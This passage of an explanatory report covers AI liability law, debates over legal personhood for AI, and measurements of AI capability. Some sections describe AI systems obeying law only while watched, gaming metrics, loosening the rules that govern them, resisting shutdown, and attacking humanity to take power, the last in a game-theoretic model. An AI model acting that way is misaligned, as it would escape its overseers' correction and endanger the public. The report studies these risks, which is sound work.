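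The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes more detailed standards. Its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and limits how hard a robot sharing a space with people may press or strike different parts of the body. The pressure limits draw on experiments in which volunteers said when it began to hurt. Humanoid robots raise a new problem because they may fall on the person they were about to hit if someone cuts their power in an emergency. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance.

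Critics of early rules can cite the force limits as an example of regulators learning from evidence. But the EU adopted its requirements for learning machines in 2023, when few workplaces had such machines. It could do so because long experience with other machines had shown what makes machines dangerous.

### A humanoid robot breaks a worker's wrist

Suppose a warehouse in Germany starts using a new humanoid robot in spring 2027. After a software update, the robot swings its arm outside its permitted area and breaks a worker's wrist. She could seek money from several sources:

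| Who might pay | Rule | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The workplace accident insurer | German social insurance law | She was injured at work |
| The robot's manufacturer | Product Liability Directive | The robot was defective and the defect caused her injury |
| The developer of its AI model | Product Liability Directive, as the maker of a component | The model was defective and caused her injury |
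| The company that installed it | Negligence | The company was careless and this caused her injury |

The accident insurer would pay for her treatment and lost earnings regardless of fault. In return, German law generally bars her from suing her employer unless it injured her deliberately. The insurer does not pay for pain and suffering, so she might also claim against the manufacturer.

She would not have to explain how the robot's software works. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as staying within its area of movement. If proving a defect is still excessively difficult because the case is technically complex,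 she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the fault came from an update under its control. If the AI model was also defective, the claimant could recover the full amount from either the manufacturer or the company that made the model, and leave them to divide the cost. If the installer had switched off a safety sensor, she could also sue the installer for negligence.

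A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could become more important as AI advances. EU countries can exclude it in some circumstances, but where they don't, the victim of an AI whose behaviour nobody understood could be left without compensation from the manufacturer.

### Losses that nobody can pay for

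Liability is meant to make companies careful by charging them for the harm they do, but a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $100 billion might have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss would be only $100 million a year. If it thinks only of its own money, it won't spend more than that on prevention, even when the public would gain far more.

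Money can't remedy an irreversible loss. A court can't compensate people who have all died, and if people had lost control of a superintelligence, no court could enforce a judgment against it or perhaps against anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be "little consolation", because civilisation could collapse with it. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful.

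Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider it for robots in 2017, along with a compensation fund. An insurer can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, which gives them a reason to improve safety before an accident. This works well for cars because insurers have records of millions of crashes. They have no such records for AI catastrophes, and a flaw in one widely used model could bring claims from all its users at once.

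Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. American reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant was required to have ¥120 billion of cover, but the government has since estimated the cost of the 2011 disaster at more than ¥20 trillion. The required cover was less than 1% of that. The state had to help pay, but after an AI catastrophe there might be no state able to do so.

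Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system did minor damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. After a catastrophe, the company might have no money left, or there might be no court to collect it. But this approach requires a near miss to happen first, and the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do reliably.

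Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He doesn't think this is close. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, offers early evidence for this view from two case studies. But Narayanan wrote the following month that agents might soon overcome the limitations it found.

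He also wrote in September that people could lose their ability to oversee AI if it began to improve itself with no human involvement. He called that process "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power, superintelligence or thresholds of harm. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, so a law against it would be anticipatory. A legislature could adopt that rule and still leave most other AI to liability law and better defences.

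## What legal status an AI more capable than people should have

A warehouse worker whose wrist is broken by a robot can claim against a company or an insurer, but not against the robot, because it has no legal personality and so can't legally owe her anything. This causes little trouble while a person or company is responsible for every machine. Some lawyers think it will matter once artificial entities act for long periods without instructions, or become too capable for anyone to direct.

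Legal personality can be partial. A company can own land and sue its debtors, but it can't marry or vote. A legislature could likewise give an AI system some duties without rights, or only a few rights.

### Two grounds for making something a person

Chesterman finds that legal systems recognise persons for two reasons, usefulness and moral worth. Treating a company as a person is useful because it can then sign a thirty-year lease even though all its shareholders may change before the lease ends, and a customer can sue it without finding out who its shareholders are. Human beings are legal persons because they matter in themselves, though the law took a long time to accept this about slaves and married women.

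There is little practical need yet to make AI a legal person. Programs already make contracts, and American law treats these as the user's contracts. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, since a slip of the pen still binds the writer. If an AI agent orders a thousand chairs when its user wanted a hundred, the supplier can bill the user. A new kind of legal person would be useful only if holding users and makers responsible had stopped working. Chesterman would first try to strengthen their accountability by requiring traceable code, strict oversight and financial security for potential harm.

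The second ground depends on whether a machine has experiences, which no test of capability can establish. For animals, courts have sometimes considered instead whether they can bear legal duties. When the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, judges refused because chimpanzees can't bear such duties. Critics replied that babies can't either. Under the judges' test, a program that can read and obey a statute might pass, while a chimpanzee, which can plainly suffer, fails. The ability to follow rules is a good reason to give something duties but poor evidence that it deserves protection.

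### The electronic person

The best-known proposal for legal personhood for robots is in the same 2017 European Parliament resolution whose recital predicted that AI could surpass human intellect. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider six ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. The last was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under this option, the most advanced autonomous machines, if not all robots, would become electronic persons and would have to pay for any harm they did.

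The argument for electronic personhood was practical. The other five suggestions concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. An electronic person with money set aside for it could pay a victim without a long dispute over whether the programmer, manufacturer or owner was at fault.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics from 14 European countries sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personality for robots. Nathalie Nevejans, who had already argued against it in her 2016 study for the Parliament, led the effort. The signatories thought supporters had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, such as a right to dignity, while one modelled on companies or trusts would still require people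 behind the robot to direct it.

The second part of the letter is weaker than it looks, because it establishes only that no existing form of legal personality fits a robot. Legislatures can create new forms, as they did for companies. Nevejans made a better argument when she told Politico that giving robots legal personality would erase the manufacturers' responsibility.

The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published later that month. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because people or existing companies were generally answerable for the harm they did. The Parliament itself agreed in an October 2020 resolution on AI liability. The resolution's rapporteur, Axel Voss, was one of the members who had tried to shorten the 2017 recital. The AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive place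 duties on people and organisations. The 2019 conclusion was about the systems of the time and would need another look if an AI system ever ran for years with nobody in charge of it.

### Chesterman's four options

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a person today and that all of them should refrain. For the longer term, in case superintelligence appears, he lists four options:

1. **Human exclusivity.** Legislatures declare that only human beings and their institutions can be legal persons, so that courts do not drift into recognising machines.
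2. **Prohibition.** The law makes it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.
3. **Agency without personality.** In fields such as trading and logistics, AI systems may act for people but never in their own name, and people remain liable.
4. **An international charter.** Countries coordinate their standards, so that none upsets the rest by recognising or rejecting AI persons alone.

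The prohibition would be hard to enforce as worded, because an inspector can find out whether a program copies itself but not whether it is self-aware. Treating an AI as an agent without legal personality is close to what the law already does, and it works while the AI takes instructions from someone. A system that had escaped control would no longer be acting for anyone, although the law could still hold responsible whoever let it escape.

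Unlike the others, the charter deals with the recognition of AI persons across borders. Chesterman expects that if one country created AI persons, others would probably recognise them. A small state that wanted registration fees could then supply AI persons to countries whose legislatures had refused to create any.

He rejects legal personality for AI now on both grounds. Granting it for convenience would let the people who built a system hide behind a "person" with no assets, and justice does not yet require it because no system has shown evidence of consciousness. He sums up his position as "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", meaning that AI should remain property for now, but the law might recognise a system that demonstrated sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

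Chesterman doesn't explain how a machine could demonstrate the first two. He warns repeatedly against mistaking eloquence for experience, so even a very convincing system would face the objection that it was only imitating people. Unless researchers work out what evidence would count, future openness to recognising AI may never lead to anything. He also observes that with a superintelligence, the question might instead be whether it would recognise us.

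### Subjects, users and makers of law

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, starts from what AI agents will do, whatever their official status. He describes a start-up founder whose only staff are AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. Any of them could break the law without the founder knowing, by copying protected designs or misleading investors. In practice, the agents are subjects of law because their conduct either complies with it or doesn't.

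Agents will also use the law. The research agent might buy data under a contract and demand a refund if the seller didn't deliver, though today it would need a person to sue on its behalf. Agents will also make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and some American judges have used it to help prepare opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt points out that an agent with influence over the rules that govern it could make them more lenient.

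Legislators usually rely on penalties to make people obey. Kolt gives three reasons why penalties may fail with AI agents:

- Developers and users may not want to build them in. A trading agent that shut down after an offence would stop earning money for its owner.
- People may be unable to disable or destroy an agent more capable than they are.
- Even a penalty that people could impose might not deter, because an agent's motives may differ greatly from those of a person or a company.

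His alternative comes from H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what happens to him if he breaks it. Hart thought this left out people who take an "internal point of view" and use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light even when nobody is watching.

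An AI agent designed to treat law as binding in this way would obey it without supervision. It might also respect a law's purpose, not just its wording. That would help with the danger, described by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, that an AI told to maximize profit legally might use loopholes so obscure that people never notice.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents to be designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An official who wants to spy on political opponents currently needs the help of other officials, some of whom may refuse. "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents that would obey illegal orders, would remove this protection. Suing afterwards may not help much, because the law often gives governments and their staff immunity.

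One proposal would make such AI agents "legal actors", which means that the law would treat an agent's actions as its own and give it duties, but need not give it rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of babies, who have rights but almost no duties. One objection is that an AI is only a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. The proposal's answer is that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

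Many crimes also require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or a disposition to pursue some end, which an AI can have without feeling anything. Current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so engineers do not have to translate every statute into code, as earlier writers assumed they would.

Slavery is an ugly precedent for imposing duties without rights, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison fails if AI systems have no interests that anyone could violate, but otherwise it is a serious objection to treating them this way.

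*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law could accommodate AI agents as legal actors but doubts that developers can make their compliance last. An agent might obey the law during tests and stop when supervision weakens. Kolt shares this doubt because AI agents often find ways to score well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. Cohen and colleagues identified the same problem with safety tests in general, and calling an agent a legal actor does not solve it.

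Obeying existing law might not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules that legislators wrote with human traders in mind.

O'Keefe and colleagues would keep developers and users responsible for making their agents obey the law. Most of their proposal's effect would probably come from that duty, because a court can fine a developer but may have no way to punish an agent. A legislature could impose the duty without deciding whether the agent is a legal actor.

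### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein would go further and give AGI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them. Their aim is to protect people, and their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. Current law would support an owner who deleted or retrained an AGI for having goals that people do not share. Threatening the AGI with punishment would add little deterrence, because it already faces deletion.

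They describe the situation as a game. People can attack the AI, which includes shutting it down or retraining it, or leave it alone. The AI can attack people, by permanently taking away their power, or leave them alone. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

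People and the AI face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

Courts could enforce small bargains between people and an AI, but a contract not to attack each other wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In a small bargain, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who destroyed it, since otherwise people could force it to trade by threatening to destroy it.

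Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. The game then looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People keep trading** | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Now trading is the best choice for each side as long as the other trades too. But if people expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking as well, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. War and peace are both stable in this game, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. People would therefore still have to judge the AI's intentions, which they find hard.

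The result also depends on the AI being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the preference is weak. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006), no more than a successful attack. With one trade a day, that means valuing gains about 20% less for each year of delay. More frequent or more valuable trades would allow more impatience, but an AI that expected its owner to replace it within months might have little reason to wait.

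Some evidence suggests that trade keeps the peace among people. In one experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have had less religious violence. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners until they went to war in 1914. An AI might also be able to replace its human trading partners with copies of itself, which none of these groups could do.

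People can benefit from trading with a more capable AI only if they still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which means that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI could spend an hour either on research worth $1,000 or on a repair that takes a person five hours. It gains by paying the person anything less than $1,000 for the repair while doing the research itself. This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it could buy another hour of its own work for $10, it would pay the person no more than $10 for the repair, which might not be enough to live on.

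The argument is most useful for systems of roughly human ability. Salib and Goldstein set aside any AI that could reliably overpower humanity, because it might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. They think many superintelligent systems would lack that power and still gain from trade. But property rights could help such a system grow richer and more capable through trade until it could overpower humanity. Kolt notes that companies used their legal recognition to shape the law in their own favour, sometimes against the public interest, and warns that AI agents could do the same.

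### The separate case from welfare

Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted, a seemingly simpler way to reassure an AI, could work with the numbers in their first table. People would still make the AI work for them and would get 3,500, while the AI would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since honouring it would leave them worse off.

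The usual argument for protecting AI systems from harm is that if a system can suffer, it is wrong to make it suffer needlessly, even if it is weak and has nothing to bargain with. This argument doesn't depend on AI surpassing people, so a system with modest abilities would have a stronger claim to protection than a superintelligence if only the first could feel pain.

Nobody knows how likely AI systems are to develop inner experience. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of it within a decade. The article adds that no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory of consciousness. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported finding representations resembling emotions inside one of the company's models. These representations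 affected the model's behaviour, but the researchers cautioned that this did not show whether it felt anything.

Salib and Goldstein advise people who worry about AI suffering to argue for contract and property rights instead. These rights would let an AI pursue whatever was good for it without anyone having to settle what that was. Given how humans treat farm animals, Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people will make large sacrifices for AI rights out of kindness. However, an AI that suffered but had nothing valuable to trade couldn't use contract and property rights to bargain for better treatment.

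Legislatures could protect such systems without making them legal persons. Cruelty laws already do this for animals, and Chesterman thinks similar laws could forbid the wanton destruction of social robots, if only to spare the feelings of people attached to them. Some precautions have few drawbacks. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models could be harmed. If the systems felt nothing, a right not to be shut down would be a much more serious mistake, particularly if it kept regulators from stopping a dangerous one.

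### Who would escape blame

If the warehouse robot had been an electronic person with €10,000 in its account, and the law had made it solely liable for the damage it did, a worker who lost a hand could recover at most €10,000, while the manufacturer kept its profits. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible if they used it to commit fraud, but Chesterman thinks electronic persons would add to a problem that company law already handles badly.

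Pope Leo XIV has made a version of this objection that goes beyond compensation. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Even if a government paid the family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon, its officers might find it easier to kill if they could say that the system had decided.

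This is a very strong objection to any legal personality that replaces the liability of owners and makers. It is weaker if the law adds the AI's liability to theirs, just as it can hold both a careless driver and the driver's employer responsible. But this gives victims nothing more unless the AI has money. Salib and Goldstein's systems might have some because they could earn it, whereas the Parliament's electronic persons would have depended on whatever fund or insurance others provided.

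### American states that have ruled it out

Much of the American legislation against legal personhood for AI comes from concern that people will shift blame to it. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants to stop people from defending themselves by saying that the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

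Four states have such laws. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Idaho's to July 2022, and the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy records that Tennessee's received its chapter number in April 2026.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personality to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personality | Enacted in 2023 |
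| Utah | Forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person | Enacted in 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personality | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; on the floor calendar on 21 April |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personality | In a House committee in April 2026 |
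| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Deny AI legal personality | Pending in June 2026 |

Some of these measures have little to do with AI. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative, Hunter Abell, introduced a bill to deny legal status to non-human things, including AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

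The Ohio and Missouri bills would also declare that AI systems are not sentient. A legislature can decide who may own property or sue, but it can't settle by vote whether a machine has feelings. In his Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that none of the nine states' measures expires or provides for a scientific review. He goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though someone would have to persuade it to.

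Rost also fears that officials will treat the matter as settled and stop studying it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. Rost suggests that laws against legal personality for AI should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or should be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either approach would leave AI without legal personality today, so legislators who want to keep companies responsible would lose nothing by agreeing.

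The wording of these laws also affects which other proposals remain possible. Tennessee's definition would still let legislators impose duties on AI agents by naming them expressly. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an official summary, explains that Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to bear liability. The bill could therefore conflict with O'Keefe and colleagues' plan for duties without rights.

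The Ohio bill would also bar AI from leadership positions in businesses, which may matter more than its declaration that AI is not a person. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, hand control to a program and then withdraw. Other scholars dispute whether this would work. If it did, the program could use the company's rights to own property and make contracts without being a legal person itself. A law that only declared AI not to be a person wouldn't prevent this.

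## How far machines already exceed people in thought and in body

Legislators who expect superintelligence next year have more reason to hurry than those who expect it in 2060. Those who would rather wait assume that AI will take over human work slowly enough for people to learn from accidents. Machines' current abilities are evidence about both when superintelligence will arrive and how quickly AI will take over human work. By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but they were still poor at judging which research was worth doing. Physical abilities were even more uneven. A humanoid robot had run a half marathon faster than any person, but robots doing housework were slow and often failed.

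### Measuring models in hours of human work

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

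Each model then attempts every task six times, with tools for running code. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated, then fit a curve to the results. The curve gives the odds that a model succeeds as (h/t)ᵝ, where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly they fall as tasks get longer.

If β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, a model has even odds of success on a 16-hour task. Its odds on a 4-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and its chance on a 64-hour task is 20%. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But for work where more than one failure in a hundred is unacceptable, the ten-minute figure would matter more than the 16-hour one.

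A model's eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an employee's job, because the professionals METR timed were new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would have been quicker.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, the best models would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually matched or beat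 the skilled people who took the same tests.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have found them hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model was then at about five hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, because a model released only two and a half months later had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

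### How much the numbers can bear

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated their lengths instead of timing people doing them. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why it needed the harder set.

Errors in the human timings also matter. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, considered what would happen if METR's timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one professional typically differs from another. Horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27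 hours into 12 or 62. An error that stretches every horizon equally does not affect the growth rate, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested, and if it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

A tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This suggests that the graph exaggerates some of the earlier progress. Progress since March 2025 is less affected because it has been in the range where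 difficulty rises steadily with length.

The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. On 18 November OpenAI published measurements of how its agents perform on its own researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. If models succeed on about half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on this work is a few hours, far below 27.

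In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the gap is growing. The exact ratios are uncertain because his projections start from an index of general benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests of the same models. But the direction agrees with what METR found about messy tasks. Predictions of when companies will replace their engineers are therefore likely to be too early if they rely on the 27-hour figure.

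Training methods explain much of the difference. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and a computer can give those rewards automatically only if it can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Rewarding a model for choosing a promising research question is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

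### What AI did to mathematics in the autumn of 2026

AI has gone furthest beyond people in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. The conjecture implies that the number of primes below any given point strays only a little from a known estimate.

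On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

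Nobody can yet read the argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that solving them was only a proxy for understanding.

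Theoretical computer science changed just as quickly. A central question in the field is how long a computer must take to solve a given kind of problem. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many researchers believed this and had built many other results on it. In October OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

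OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is about as hard as finding the best one. *The Mathocalypse*, by Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. That is further evidence against Farrell and colleagues' comparison of models to libraries.

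Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, so that result shows what an expert and a model can do together. Anthropic reported that one of its models found the core of its own fast method for 3-SAT with no human input, which makes that result better evidence of what a model can do alone.

We can infer less about reliability from these successes. A model can fail at a proof a thousand times with little harm, because the checking program rejects every failed attempt and the mathematician needs only one valid proof. A hospital can't use a system that way unless it can detect wrong diagnoses just as reliably.

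### Forecasts and judgement

Forecasting is a useful way to compare people with AI because nobody can look up the answers in advance, and forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. AFP reported that AI systems took first and second place in its Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

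A separate comparison set a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means giving about 22% more probability to the actual outcome, for example 61% where the rival gave 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means giving about a quarter of one per cent more. The professionals forecast much better than the public, so AI now forecasts better than nearly everyone on short-term questions about world events.

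Models do much worse when they have to judge research. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck alone moves a score by about 5 points in either direction, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did not improve on that score. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

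METR found the same weakness with different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

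This weakness matters greatly to Good's intelligence explosion, because a self-improving AI must decide what to try next. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Models can evidently speed up research a lot while people supply the judgement, but nobody has shown that research would continue at that speed without them.

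### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics at the University of California and the University of Virginia argued that today's language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026). They wrote, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". If they are right, the encounter that Avi Loeb expected within a decade has already happened.

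They start from how people judge each other. No employer demands that an applicant be good at everything, and no one person is. Nor does general intelligence require a human-like mind or abilities beyond any human's. Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out the three levels of evidence they propose:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold medals in student olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
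- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries of a kind that few people ever make.

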